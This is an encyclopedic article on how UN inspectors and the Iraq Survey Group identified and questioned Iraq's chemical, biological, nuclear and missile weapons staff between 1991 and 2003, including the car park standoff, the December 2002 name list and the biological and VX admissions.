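# Iraqi weapons scientists under UN inspections and after the 2003 invasion

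## Iraq's weapons programmes, their staff and the UN inspectors

Between 1991 and 2003 international inspectors worked in Iraq to find and eliminate the country's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected for about four months before the US-led invasion of March 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear programme in both periods. Inspectors searched buildings, destroyed equipment, and tried to find and question the scientists, engineers and managers who had worked on the weapons. After the invasion a US-led body, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), continued the questioning.

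### What Iraq built before 1991

Iraq began a very large arms build-up in the early 1970s and paid for it with oil. By 1990 the country had 17 million people and an army of over a million men, according to *Iraq Disarmed* (2023) by Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman. During its 1980–1988 war with Iran, Iraq repeatedly used chemical weapons on soldiers and civilians, as a UN expert group confirmed at the time. In August 1990 it invaded Kuwait, and an international coalition drove it out the following February.

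The chemical programme was the most developed of the four. Its main site, near Samarra, began as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production and later became the Muthanna State Establishment. The biological programme was much smaller and had a dedicated plant at Al Hakam. Iraq eventually declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agent. Iraq bought 819 Scud-B missiles from the Soviet Union, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, and its engineers modified some to fly further.

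Iraq pursued its nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* describes four groups inside the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission that worked under the code name Petrochemical 3. Two looked for ways to enrich uranium, one did computer modelling and one worked on the weapon itself. They had not succeeded by 1991. According to Squassoni (2003) in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, they had a crude weapon design and a crash plan to divert highly enriched uranium that was under IAEA safeguards, but no weapons-grade material of their own.

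The Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), a state body run by Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, took over the central management of the weapons programmes in 1987. Ekéus puts its workforce at over half a million people, who made about a hundred types of weapon, most of them conventional. Until the MIC ended with the regime in 2003, its companies employed most of the people the inspectors wanted to meet.

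Central management let Iraq move skills and equipment from one programme to another. *Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's Compendium of what the inspectors had learned, gives many examples. Muthanna supplied the first staff, equipment and premises for the military biological programme, and later the munitions for its trials. It also helped develop the technology for making a missile fuel. When the Atomic Energy Commission wanted casings for a radiological bomb, a device that scatters irradiated material, the MIC authorised Muthanna to make them. Muthanna made 100 and sent 75 to another plant, Al Qaa Qaa, for completion. A chemical weapons engineer might therefore know something about nuclear work that an inspector could miss by asking him only about chemistry.

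### Resolution 687 and the division of work

On 3 April 1991, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of all its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the facilities that supported them. It had to give the IAEA control of all its material usable in nuclear weapons. Within fifteen days it had to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything covered. It also had to promise never to acquire such weapons again and accept long-term monitoring of its compliance. The embargo on Iraqi exports, above all oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met these requirements.

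The declaration had to list items, but the disarmament paragraphs did not require Iraq to name the people who had worked on the weapons. The only clause on weapons personnel required other states to stop anyone on their territory from supplying Iraq with people for training or technical support.

UNSCOM was responsible for the chemical, biological and missile work. Its chairman reported directly to the Security Council rather than to the Secretary-General, which Ekéus calls unique in UN history. The United States had wanted UNSCOM to take the nuclear work too, because the IAEA's inspections before the war had missed a large secret programme, but France and Britain insisted on a role for the agency. The compromise gave the task personally to Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, which kept the agency's more cautious governing bodies out of it. In practice a group of experts in Vienna,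 the Action Team, did the work. UNSCOM paid for the team, arranged its transport and formally decided which undeclared nuclear sites to inspect. Ekéus is hardly a neutral witness on the IAEA's failings. According to Squassoni, UNSCOM and the IAEA clashed over sharing information and over how aggressively to inspect, and there were reports of friction between Ekéus and Blix.

UNMOVIC, which Blix came out of retirement to lead, took over UNSCOM's part of the work. Governments had seconded and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff, which brought in experienced people quickly. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, another chapter of the Compendium, acknowledges that this also fed a strong perception that the commission was under American influence. UNMOVIC's own inspectors and analysts were UN employees. UNMOVIC also separated the staff who planned and ran inspections from those who analysed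 the results, because UNSCOM's small headquarters had done both and had little time for analysis.

The National Monitoring Directorate was the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors day to day. It supplied their escorts and produced the witnesses they asked for. The officials who accompanied inspectors or sat in on interviews became known as minders.

### From the ceasefire to the invasion

Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April 1991. In its first declaration, on 18 April, it listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. In late June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnetic fields. Iraq later surrendered the machines.

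During 1991 Iraq also destroyed a large part of its undeclared weapons, and documents along with them, without inspectors present. This shaped all the later inspections.

Cooperation improved unevenly for a while from 1992. Iraq gave up large declared stocks under UN supervision; Squassoni counts 38,500 chemical munitions and 480,000 litres of agent destroyed by the end of 1998. The inspectors could account for all but two of the about 130 Scuds left after the war. Hussein Kamel's defection to Jordan in 1995 brought much new information and led Iraq to admit that it had hidden missiles and components. It also made the inspectors more inclined to doubt what Iraq told them afterwards. By then the permanent members of the Council had begun to split over sanctions. Iraq increasingly obstructed the inspectors during 1998, and they withdrew in December, just before American and British air strikes.

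No inspector worked in Iraq for almost four years. The Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, but Iraq did not let it in until the United States was openly threatening war. On 8 November 2002, in *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, the Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply and strengthened the inspectors' powers, including their power to interview Iraqis in private. Inspections began on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq delivered a 12,000-page declaration that largely repeated earlier ones and maintained that the country had no weapons of mass destruction. UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out about 750 inspections at 550 sites. Blix and his IAEA counterpart, Mohamed ElBaradei, generally described Iraqi cooperation as good on process and poor on substance. American and British forces attacked on 19 March 2003.

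The ISG then searched the country and found that the stockpiles no longer existed. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, but no credible sign that production had resumed. Saddam Hussein had also ended the nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though the ISG admitted that it lacked the evidence to document complete destruction. After the inspectors left in 1998, however, Iraq had worked on missile designs beyond the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 had been true on the main question of whether it still held stocks of banned weapons, but almost nobody outside the country could have confirmed it.

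### How many people worked on the weapons

No complete register of the workforce exists. The best estimates come from UNMOVIC's Compendium, which drew on Iraqi declarations, interviews and documents.

| Programme | People directly involved | What is known of them |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1,500 to 2,000, from 1981 to 1991 | About 60 with PhDs, 200 engineers and 600 technicians |
| Biological | About 100 | About 25 key people in research, production, testing and weaponisation |
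| Missile | Uncertain, probably hundreds | A few generals in the main managerial roles |
| Nuclear | Several thousand (ISG, as cited by UNMOVIC); about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers (David Kay, 1991) | Mainly in and around the Atomic Energy Commission |

The chemical estimate is the firmest. About 1,000 of the people it counts worked at the Samarra site in the late 1980s. It leaves out hundreds more who made munitions, obtained raw materials or put up buildings for the programme at other establishments. UNMOVIC calls its biological figure only "a very rough approximation". The missile total is vaguer still because shorter-range missiles were legal, the same engineers could work on both these and the banned longer-range ones, and ordinary military units maintained the weapons.

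Estimates of the nuclear programme's staff differ several-fold. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports the figures that Kay, who led some of the first IAEA inspections, gave the US Senate in October 1991, only months after inspections began. His count of 20,000 workers probably includes many people with no special knowledge of weapons. Squassoni mentions only "thousands" of scientists. The safest conclusion is that the nuclear staff outnumbered the chemical staff, and UNMOVIC was not willing to claim more than that.

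Even with Kay's high figure, the four programmes together had about 30,000 staff, or about 6 per cent of the payroll Ekéus gives for the MIC. Far fewer people had rare knowledge. The PhD specialists in the chemical programme and the key people in the biological programme together numbered fewer than a hundred.

### Why inspectors cared about people

UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had made full accounting impossible by destroying weapons in secret, since the inspectors could neither count the destroyed items nor read complete records of them. At the end of 1998 they still did not know what had become of about 31,600 chemical munitions, 550 mustard gas bombs and 4,000 tons of the chemicals Iraq used to make its agents. The nuclear inspectors had met a similar problem in their first weeks. An IAEA account of an early inspection describes a team looking for traces of a secret programme where no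 building or equipment remained. In such cases the people who had done the work were often the best source left, because they could tell the inspectors what a plant had made, how much, and where to dig for the remains.

Testimony settled little unless investigators could check it against other evidence. Rihab Taha, who headed the bacterial weapons work, told the ISG that she had kept seed stocks, the starter cultures for growing agent, until early 1992 and had then destroyed them. The ISG could not verify this, and another Iraqi official had kept some seed stocks until 2003. Staff of the biological programme had also concealed how they moved and destroyed bulk agent in 1991. They admitted this only several months after the invasion, when the government that had required the concealment was gone.

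The staff were also of interest because they could start again. According to an assessment reproduced by the Acronym Institute, there were no indications by December 1998 that Iraq retained any physical capability to produce useful amounts of nuclear weapons material, but the people who had tried to produce it remained. The IAEA had already said that a uranium enrichment component Iraqi scientists developed in 1988 and 1989 probably had no practical importance for the weapons programme, but showed how capable and persistent they were. On the biological side, the ISG considered the former staff's know-how the most important asset Iraq still had. It estimated that Iraq could have restarted an elementary biological programme within weeks or months of deciding to, and could have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months.

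This know-how is partly practical, and written plans do not fully replace it. UNMOVIC suggests that Taha's team got further than a separate team at the Al Hazen Institute, perhaps because some members of Taha's team had hands-on experience from Muthanna and Al Taji.

Saddam Hussein seems to have taken much the same view. The ISG's chapter *Nuclear* opens with his instruction to keep the nuclear scientists together so they would be available when needed. From about 1992 Iraq moved many of them to related jobs in the MIC. The regime barred former nuclear weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it raised pay to keep its staff. The missile engineers were easier to keep because the 150-kilometre rule left them a legal programme to work on.

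None of this amounted to an active weapons programme. The ISG found that Iraq's nuclear expertise decayed after 1991 despite efforts to preserve it, and found no concerted attempt to restart the nuclear programme. The evidence for its view that Saddam meant to rebuild once sanctions ended is weaker than for its finding on the stockpiles. There was no written plan, and the case relies heavily on what his lieutenants said they had understood. Many of them were in detention when they spoke and feared prosecution. Few other people in Iraq could run its civilian chemical industry, so former weapons chemists would have worked in its plants whether or not anyone intended to use them for weapons again. After interviewing the chemists and inspecting the sites, the ISG concluded that it would not be able to determine whether anyone had that intention.

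## How inspectors learned who had worked on the weapons

Inspectors gained an explicit right to the names of Iraq's weapons staff only in November 2002, under Resolution 1441. Before that they had to assemble a list themselves, and any part of their work could turn up names. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) divides the commission's work into five kinds: studying Iraq's declarations, inspecting sites, interviewing staff, looking for documents, and asking other governments for information.

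### Declarations and documents

During the 1990s Iraq submitted several accounts of each programme that named some of the staff. Iraq called these accounts full, final and complete, but UNSCOM concluded that its disclosures had never been complete and that Iraq had substantially misled it for the first four years. Inspectors could learn about anyone the government left out only from other sources.

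According to UNMOVIC, Iraq declared about 200 people who had worked on chemical weapons, and inspectors identified another 1,400 from documents. Iraq had therefore declared about an eighth of the known names. The programme's workforce was estimated at 1,500 to 2,000, so if that estimate is right, inspectors could name at least 80 per cent of it.

The 12.5 per cent figure slightly understates Iraq's contribution. UNMOVIC counts papers that Iraq handed over together with papers that inspectors found, so some of the 1,400 names also came from Iraq, though not as a list of staff. The figure also counts a laboratory head and a driver equally. The programme had only about 260 PhD specialists and engineers, so 200 well-chosen names could have covered most of them.

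The documents included scientific, production and financial reports, correspondence, Muthanna's telephone directory, and records of meetings of the ruling Ba'ath party. A directory could name anyone with an extension, and a technical report could link a person to a particular agent or process. Party records might include people who never signed a report. This variety helped because no single employer's records would have covered all the staff. They included army Chemical Corps officers who had trained in the United States, the Soviet Union and Egypt, chemistry graduates, refinery technicians, air force weapons specialists and some foreign workers.

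Iraq repeatedly told UNSCOM that documents no longer existed or that it could not find them, but often inspectors then found them or Iraq produced them. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) recounts that after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over boxes of research papers, plans, photographs and videotapes from his chicken farm. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had released only selected categories of documents and kept the rest.

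In early 2003 inspectors found about 3,000 more pages in a scientist's private home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said that research staff sometimes took papers home. In *An Update on Inspection*, his briefing to the Security Council on 27 January, Blix (2003) said he suspected that Iraq was deliberately placing documents in private homes to make them hard to find. If he was right, inspectors who were using documents to identify scientists also needed scientists' names to know which homes to search.

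### The car park in Baghdad

The most public struggle over documents, in September 1991, concerned the nuclear programme. David Kay was in Baghdad with a team of 44 inspectors, whom Iraqi authorities detained twice in one week, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight* (1991). UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* reports that the team found large amounts of documentation on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iraqi officials took some of it back. It also reports that the inspectors refused to give up a second set of papers. Iraq would not let them leave the site with it, so they stayed in the car park for four days. A caption in the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* gives three days.

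The two sides disagreed about what the papers were. Iraqi officials said they were mainly personnel records and did not prove that Iraq had an advanced nuclear weapons programme, according to a summary of that week's radio news in Past Daily's *55 Hours In Baghdad And A Word From Kimberly Bergalis*. Kay said in a television interview that his team was close to finding out "the true scope and nature" of the programme. Both may have been right, since the staff records of a secret programme would show how large it was and who ran it. They would also be very useful to inspectors deciding whom to question.

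Iraq gave way under UN pressure but demanded an inventory. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* that the soldiers around the car park withdrew after Kay and Iraqi officials signed an agreement on how to prepare the inventory. The inspectors were to copy the papers and videocassettes for Iraq and list everything on each roll of their film, so Iraq would know exactly what they had.

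Later that year another team questioned Iraqi officials about the design of the weapon, partly on the basis of confidential Iraqi reports obtained in the September inspection. According to the team's findings, which the United Nations circulated, the officials gave vague and general answers, especially on points drawn from those reports.

### Witnesses and foreign governments

Inspectors also learned names from interviews. It is hard to tell how many, because Blix's total of the names known to UNSCOM combines people UNSCOM had interviewed with people it had found in documents and elsewhere. Interviews probably mattered most for the biological programme, because UNMOVIC estimated the staff there from declarations and interviews, while for the chemical programme it also had the directory and the reports.

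Relying on witnesses was risky because a witness with a government minder beside him had good reason not to mention a colleague whom the government had not named to inspectors.

Foreign intelligence seems to have helped inspectors more with finding places to search than with identifying people who had worked on the weapons. About a dozen countries had given UNMOVIC potentially relevant information by the end of February 2003, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), and inspectors used much of it in the field. When Blix described such information to the Council, he spoke of hidden missiles, chemical weapons being moved and mobile biological laboratories.

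Other governments could in principle have supplied many names. About 80 per cent of the chemical programme's PhD specialists and 40 per cent of its engineers had studied or trained abroad, so foreign universities and companies would have had records of them. But those records would have shown only who had the skills, and UNMOVIC's interviews suggest that Iraq recruited only a few of its many foreign-trained graduates for the weapons programmes.

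### The list of December 2002

When inspections resumed, Blix used the new right to ask Iraq for the names of everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on the weapons and missile programmes. He had announced the request during talks in Baghdad in November. Iraq then left names out of several chapters of its 7 December declaration, saying it expected a separate request.

The request for names followed on 12 December, in a letter to General Amir al-Saadi, whom UNMOVIC counts among the key managers of the old missile programme. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002) said he had suggested that Iraq work down a pyramid, from the leaders of each programme to managers, scientists, engineers and technicians. Iraq could leave out the basic workers. He wanted the names by the end of the year.

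The National Monitoring Directorate delivered a list of over 500 names on 28 December, according to an IAEA press statement (2002). In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) reported on 9 January that it named 117 people from the chemical programme, 120 from the biological and 156 from the missile programme. These add up to 393, so the other hundred or more were presumably nuclear staff. Blix called the response inadequate. The list did not even include everyone Iraq had named in its earlier declarations.

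On 27 January Blix compared the roughly 400 names Iraq had supplied for its chemical, biological and missile programmes with the more than 3,500 people UNSCOM had known of in those programmes. Iraq had named at most about 11 per cent of them, or 14 per cent with the 80 or so names it added after talks in Baghdad that month. The share for the chemical programme alone was similar.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Blix had told Iraq to leave out basic workers and the 3,500 may include many of them. UNMOVIC made a better comparison in March. By then Iraq had listed fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for the entire chemical programme, according to UN News' *In Iraq, UN continues supervising destruction of missiles*. UNMOVIC's databases held over 325 people who had done chemical weapons research or held responsible positions in making the agents at Muthanna alone.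 Even if everyone on Iraq's list had belonged to that group, Iraq would have named only about 40 per cent of it. So Iraq had left out many people with real knowledge as well as junior staff. It handed over the names of another 183 people from the chemical programme in mid-March, days before the invasion.

In *Securing WMD Expertise*, Smallwood and Liimatainen call the list of about 500 names incomplete and padded with people who had no background in these weapons. They do not say how many of the names were padding. One of the two writers had run an American programme in Baghdad that tried to find civilian work for the weapons experts, and its staff had struggled to identify those experts. Inspectors could detect an omission by comparing the list with their own records, but they might have had to interview a person listed as padding to find out that he or she knew nothing.

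Smallwood and Liimatainen describe Iraq's handling of its experts before the war as a shell game, but they also think that even Iraqi officials probably had no complete list of them. Both claims are plausible. Iraq had destroyed many of its records, and much of the chemical workforce had left the weapons programme more than a decade before 2002. But lost records do not explain why Iraq omitted people it had already declared to the UN, or why al-Saadi, who had inside knowledge of the missile programme, could not produce a better list at the first attempt. The missing names were still poor evidence of hidden weapons, since the stockpiles no longer existed.

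Under pressure from the inspectors, Iraq provided more names in February 2003, when it sent lists of people who had taken part in the secret destruction of weapons in 1991. Blix (2003), in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, argued that if Iraq still had such detailed information about who took part, it must also have records of how much they destroyed. That does not quite follow, because officials could have collected the names by asking former managers.

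The names were still valuable. The Arms Control Association counts 31 lists of scientists in *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned materials. Some of these people had helped to destroy anthrax, and what had happened to the anthrax was one of the most important open questions. The inspectors left Iraq before they could interview them.

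### What a list could and could not show

Blix wanted the names so that inspectors could choose people to interview and find out where former weapons staff now worked. He told the Council on 9 January that if Iraq could show that people from a banned programme had moved to permitted work, this would give some support to its claim that the programme had ended. Some Iraqis had called the request spying, which he rejected.

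The list was not enough on its own, because knowing that a chemist made mustard gas in 1986 does not show what he was doing in 2002. Blix had made a similar point in December, when he said that a list of people, like a list of sites, creates no confidence until documents or other evidence support it.

Even a current job title was weak evidence in Iraq, because the MIC's companies did both military and civilian work. Smallwood and Liimatainen cite the Tariq company, which was supposed to make pesticides but had played a key part in the chemical weapons programme. Many of the known chemical weapons experts still worked there in 2003, although there is little evidence that it made such weapons in the years just before the invasion. An inspector who traced a chemist to Tariq would still not have known whether he had given up weapons work.

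The inspectors' own records were also out of date. Muthanna's directory and reports described a workforce that had dispersed after 1991, and UNSCOM had added no names since it left in 1998. A graduate who joined a secret programme in 1999 would not have appeared in any of these sources. The request of December 2002 did cover current staff, but Iraq maintained that it had no banned programmes and therefore no current staff to declare. It would have given the same answer if it had been hiding a programme. Blix acknowledged in March 2003 that UNMOVIC had much less information about the years after 1998 than about earlier years.

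To find newer staff, inspectors had to go where people were working. ElBaradei told the Security Council in January 2003 that the IAEA had interviewed a great number of scientists, managers and technicians, mostly at their workplaces during unannounced inspections (Scoop, *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*). Inspectors might meet an engineer this way who was on nobody's list, and they could see at least some of what he was working on.

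## Interviews under UNSCOM, 1991 to 1998

Inspectors gained the right to interview Iraqis in May 1991, when Iraq accepted detailed inspection rules under heavy pressure from the Security Council. Over the next seven years UNSCOM questioned scientists, engineers, managers and officials about the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The clearest examples of what it learned from these interviews concern the biological programme and the nerve agent VX. In both cases Iraq kept to a false account for years and then changed it.

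### How an interview ran

Formal interviews were separate from the conversations inspectors had with managers and department heads during site visits. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors sometimes announced interviews in advance so that the right people would be there. This also gave officials time to prepare the witness. Even with notice, Iraq did not always produce the people inspectors had asked for.

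More than one inspector normally took part, with an interpreter if the witness wanted to speak Arabic. Many scientists spoke fluent English, and some spoke French or Russian. Minders could sit in, and inspectors taped or filmed some sessions. The Iraqi side seems to have kept records too. *Meeting between UN Biological Inspectors and Iraqi Officials Including Dr. Rihab Taha* (1993), an entry in the Wilson Center's archive, concerns a discussion of the history of Iraq's biological weapons work. It comes from an American collection of captured Iraqi files, so officials who were not at the meeting could probably find out what each person had said.

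Silverman (2002), in *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*, spoke to UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, and its senior biological weapons specialist, Richard Spertzel. She was writing for a US State Department news service just after the Council passed Resolution 1441. Both men expected Iraq to obstruct the new inspectors, but they were describing things they had seen. Duelfer said that people in Iraq were "just terrified to speak". Spertzel recalled minders turning up late, so that a team due to leave at 7:30 a.m. left at 9:30.

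Duelfer also said that Iraq compiled detailed profiles of the inspectors and their expertise. In one case an Iraqi official asked a new member of Spertzel's team how far it was from Salt Lake City to Minneapolis. She had moved between the two cities a few days before flying to Iraq. The Iraqi side might therefore have known which subjects its questioners understood well.

UNMOVIC describes a "delicate balance" in questioning witnesses. Inspectors wanted information, but they had to phrase their questions carefully because a witness who made a mistake or accidentally embarrassed the regime could be in danger. This must have made it harder to press witnesses on the points that Iraq was hiding.

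### Checking the answers

Inspectors asked what a plant had made and in what quantity, where its supplies came from, and what had happened to the weapons. They then compared the answers with import records, information from foreign suppliers, Iraqi documents, laboratory samples and other witnesses' accounts. These accounts were probably the weakest check, since all the witnesses answered to the same government.

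UNSCOM used physical evidence to check Iraq's account of its biological missile warheads. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 of them at the same time in July 1991. Inspectors collected evidence at the place Iraq had named, and UNSCOM consulted a group of outside experts. In its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM reported that the evidence contradicted the claim and indicated that Iraq had kept some of the warheads longer. But it found most of Iraq's explanation of how it had destroyed its special warheads plausible. An important error in a largely plausible account is hard to detect by questioning alone.

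UNMOVIC concluded from its missile work that documents had been more reliable than interviews, because people's memories and points of view affected what they said. But Iraq gave inspectors forged and misleading papers, and its staff tried to remove genuine ones. Spertzel told Silverman about a search at a university for records on ricin, a poison from castor beans. The inspectors had blocked the stairways when a man came running down with papers that he said were his wife's medical records. The papers turned out to be important documents on the ricin programme.

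### Rihab Taha and the biological programme

Iraq prepared for questions about biological weapons before the first inspectors arrived. It cleaned the production sites, removed records, altered equipment and worked out cover stories, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned*. In 1991 it admitted only to research at one site, Salman Pak. It described Al Hakam, its dedicated weapons plant, as a factory for vaccines or for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from micro-organisms.

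Taha and her colleagues defended this account to the inspectors. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, records that she consistently failed to report all the sites and items she was supposed to. Spertzel once told her that she knew the inspectors knew she was lying, and asked why she lied. She replied that "it is not a lie when you are ordered to lie." Nasir Hindawi, whom The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* calls the former head of the programme, gave CNN a similar explanation in 2003. He said he had been instructed to describe Al Hakam as peaceful, but that "the inspectors were not fooled".

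Hindawi was too generous, because some of the inspectors were fooled, at least for a while. The first team to visit Al Hakam, in September 1991, disagreed about it. The executive summary of its report said there was "absolutely no evidence" that the plant had taken part in a weapons programme, while its debriefing report called the plant "highly suspicious". The plant had bunker-style buildings and air defences, which are unusual for an animal feed factory. But the samples came back negative, and the team thought nobody would make dangerous organisms in a building with such poor containment. Iraq had accepted more risk to its workers than the inspectors thought possible. CBW Events describes a later report that made the same mistake about containment and concluded that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological work.

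According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM reviewed all its information in autumn 1994 and tried to compare the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing micro-organisms) Iraq had acquired with their known uses. The review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam had made biological agents, and inspectors followed up with further visits and interviews with more than 50 Iraqis.

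A government had supplied information about the media imports. Inspectors found 22 tonnes of unused media at several sites, but another 20 tonnes were missing. Iraq said that hospitals had used the missing media to diagnose patients. The Trench reports that inspectors rejected this because the types and amounts were unsuitable for Iraqi hospitals and suggested industrial-scale production. Iraq then offered documents to support its claim, but inspectors found that they were forged, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*.

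This happened in March 1995, when at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift the trade sanctions. The evidence convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme. Iraq continued to deny it until July, when it admitted making biological agents at Al Hakam.

Iraq did not admit that it had put the agents into bombs and missile warheads until after Hussein Kamel left the country in August. It then also admitted making agents at two civilian sites, a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dora and an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah. Inspectors had visited the vaccine plant between 1991 and 1995 and concluded that it was legitimate, but they never questioned its ordinary staff. UNMOVIC thinks those employees must have noticed a change, because a different organisation had started paying their salaries and workmen had put up new walls.

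UNMOVIC lists full declarations on the biological programme from 1995, 1996 and 1997, so Iraq revised its account twice after the admissions. The 1997 declaration still left out the movements of bulk agent that the Iraq Survey Group uncovered after the invasion.

### Hussein Kamel in Amman

UN officials interviewed Kamel in Jordan soon after he defected, with no minder present. He was perhaps the most senior witness they ever had, since he had run the weapons programmes. According to the UN's notes of the meeting, which became public in early 2003, he told them that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself.

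The Iraq Survey Group's findings later largely supported Hussein Kamel's account, but inspectors had little reason to rely on his word at the time. He had been in charge while Iraq was deceiving them, and he could not replace the missing records of what Iraq had destroyed. After reading the documents from his chicken farm, UNSCOM withdrew some of the favourable conclusions it had reported to the Council, because it had reached them by accepting Iraq's declarations as true.

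UNMOVIC also reports that interviews with Kamel and other senior Iraqis showed that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting banned work. The history of the missile programme supports this testimony, though an inspection agency might be expected to welcome it. Iraq tried to hide some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them once the monitoring system was fully working, and resumed such work only after the inspectors had left. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Duelfer judged that inspectors reduced what Iraq could do but could not stop it entirely.

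### VX

In 1991 Iraq said it had done only laboratory research on VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence that the work had gone much further. The following year Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of the main chemicals needed for it, and had acquired about 650 tonnes of other ingredients. It acknowledged deciding to hide parts of this work from UNSCOM, and said it had secretly destroyed all the VX and many of the records in 1991.

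UNMOVIC gives unusually specific credit to the different methods that exposed the programme:

| Method | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Import and purchase records | Showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of ingredients |
| Former suppliers | Supported the purchase records |
| Document searches | Turned up some records of VX work |
| Interviews with scientists and technicians | Helped to identify gaps in Iraq's declarations |
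| Debriefings of defectors | Added information about putting VX into weapons |
| Sampling | Found chemicals that VX leaves behind as it breaks down |

Interviews are on the list, but UNMOVIC does not credit them with revealing the production. They showed inspectors where Iraq's account was incomplete, so inspectors could look for purchases or documents that filled the gaps. Inspectors' samples revealed traces of VX on production equipment only in 1997, after inspectors had established that Iraq made the agent and had identified the plant.

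The new account was also incomplete. Iraq provided documents on its production in 1988, but nothing that UNSCOM could verify for 1990. It also denied ever putting VX into weapons. In 1998 one national laboratory found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed, but Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories then tested other fragments and all found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible trace of a nerve agent, not necessarily VX. International experts who met that October nevertheless concluded that the evidence of VX conflicted with Iraq's statements.

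Iraq still did not change its position. After the invasion, the ISG collected testimony that Iraq had used three aerial bombs filled with VX. UNMOVIC notes this but says nobody found conclusive evidence of VX on the battlefield. If the testimony is accurate, Iraq was still lying about the weapons two years after it admitted making VX.

### Did interviews produce the admissions?

Questioning alone did not persuade Iraq to abandon its story in either case. Each time, Iraq admitted roughly what inspectors could already show, or what it had reason to think they would soon find out. It denied making biological agents through about four years of inspections and interviews, then admitted production at Al Hakam within months of the discovery about the growth media. It added the bombs, the warheads and the civilian sites only when Kamel was in Jordan and could tell the UN about them. On VX, inspectors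 had evidence by 1995, and Iraq made its larger declaration in 1996.

Evidence was not always enough, as the dispute about VX in the warheads shows. It may also have worked more through the Security Council than through the interviews. Iraq's forged papers on growth media lost it the support of countries that wanted to end sanctions, and it probably had less to gain from denial after that. Taha could not have decided to end the denials herself. If she was answering under orders, as she told Spertzel, inspectors were questioning the government through her. Better questions might have shown that her story was false, but they would not have changed her orders.

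Interviews were more useful once Iraq had conceded the basic facts. In 1998, for example, General al-Saadi told inspectors that Iraq had meant its biological weapons as a stopgap until the nuclear programme succeeded. Inspectors could not have learned this from import records. But his account is hard to confirm, and as a senior official he had good reason to present the programme in a favourable light.

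These are only two cases, and both concern programmes that Iraq had decided at a high level to hide, so they are weaker evidence of what a junior employee might have revealed by accident. UNSCOM never found out what the staff at the Al Dora vaccine plant would have said, because it did not ask them. UNMOVIC gives related advice about missiles. Iraq's main weakness there was a shortage of skilled welders, metal workers and machine operators, so inspectors who wanted to know what Iraq could build had to look well below the top managers.

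### How well UNSCOM asked

The poor results were partly UNSCOM's fault. UNMOVIC says that inspectors often asked vague questions, hoping for a revealing answer, and that this was not productive. Few knew interviewing techniques, and each used whatever approach suited his or her personality and knowledge. UNSCOM gave its chief inspectors three days' training in Bahrain before a mission and the others none. Its seconded staff were not always available for a second mission, so new inspectors spent much of their time learning about the sites and the Iraqis they were meeting. The Iraqis had often been answering questions on the same subject for years.

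Witnesses could also know more about the technology than the people questioning them. Some missile inspectors had never worked on the system they were examining, while the Iraqi engineers worked on it every day. The inspectors' opinions ranged from thinking Iraq's missile skills were very basic to thinking its engineers were extremely clever.

Language caused further trouble. Many interpreters came from other Arab countries and did not always know Iraqi usage, and few could cope with missile guidance, chemistry and microbiology. When a second translator checked a document, the two translations often differed, sometimes markedly. Most spoken answers had no such check. Some audio recordings were unintelligible, and some video was almost useless. Inspectors who compared notes afterwards found they had understood the same answers very differently.

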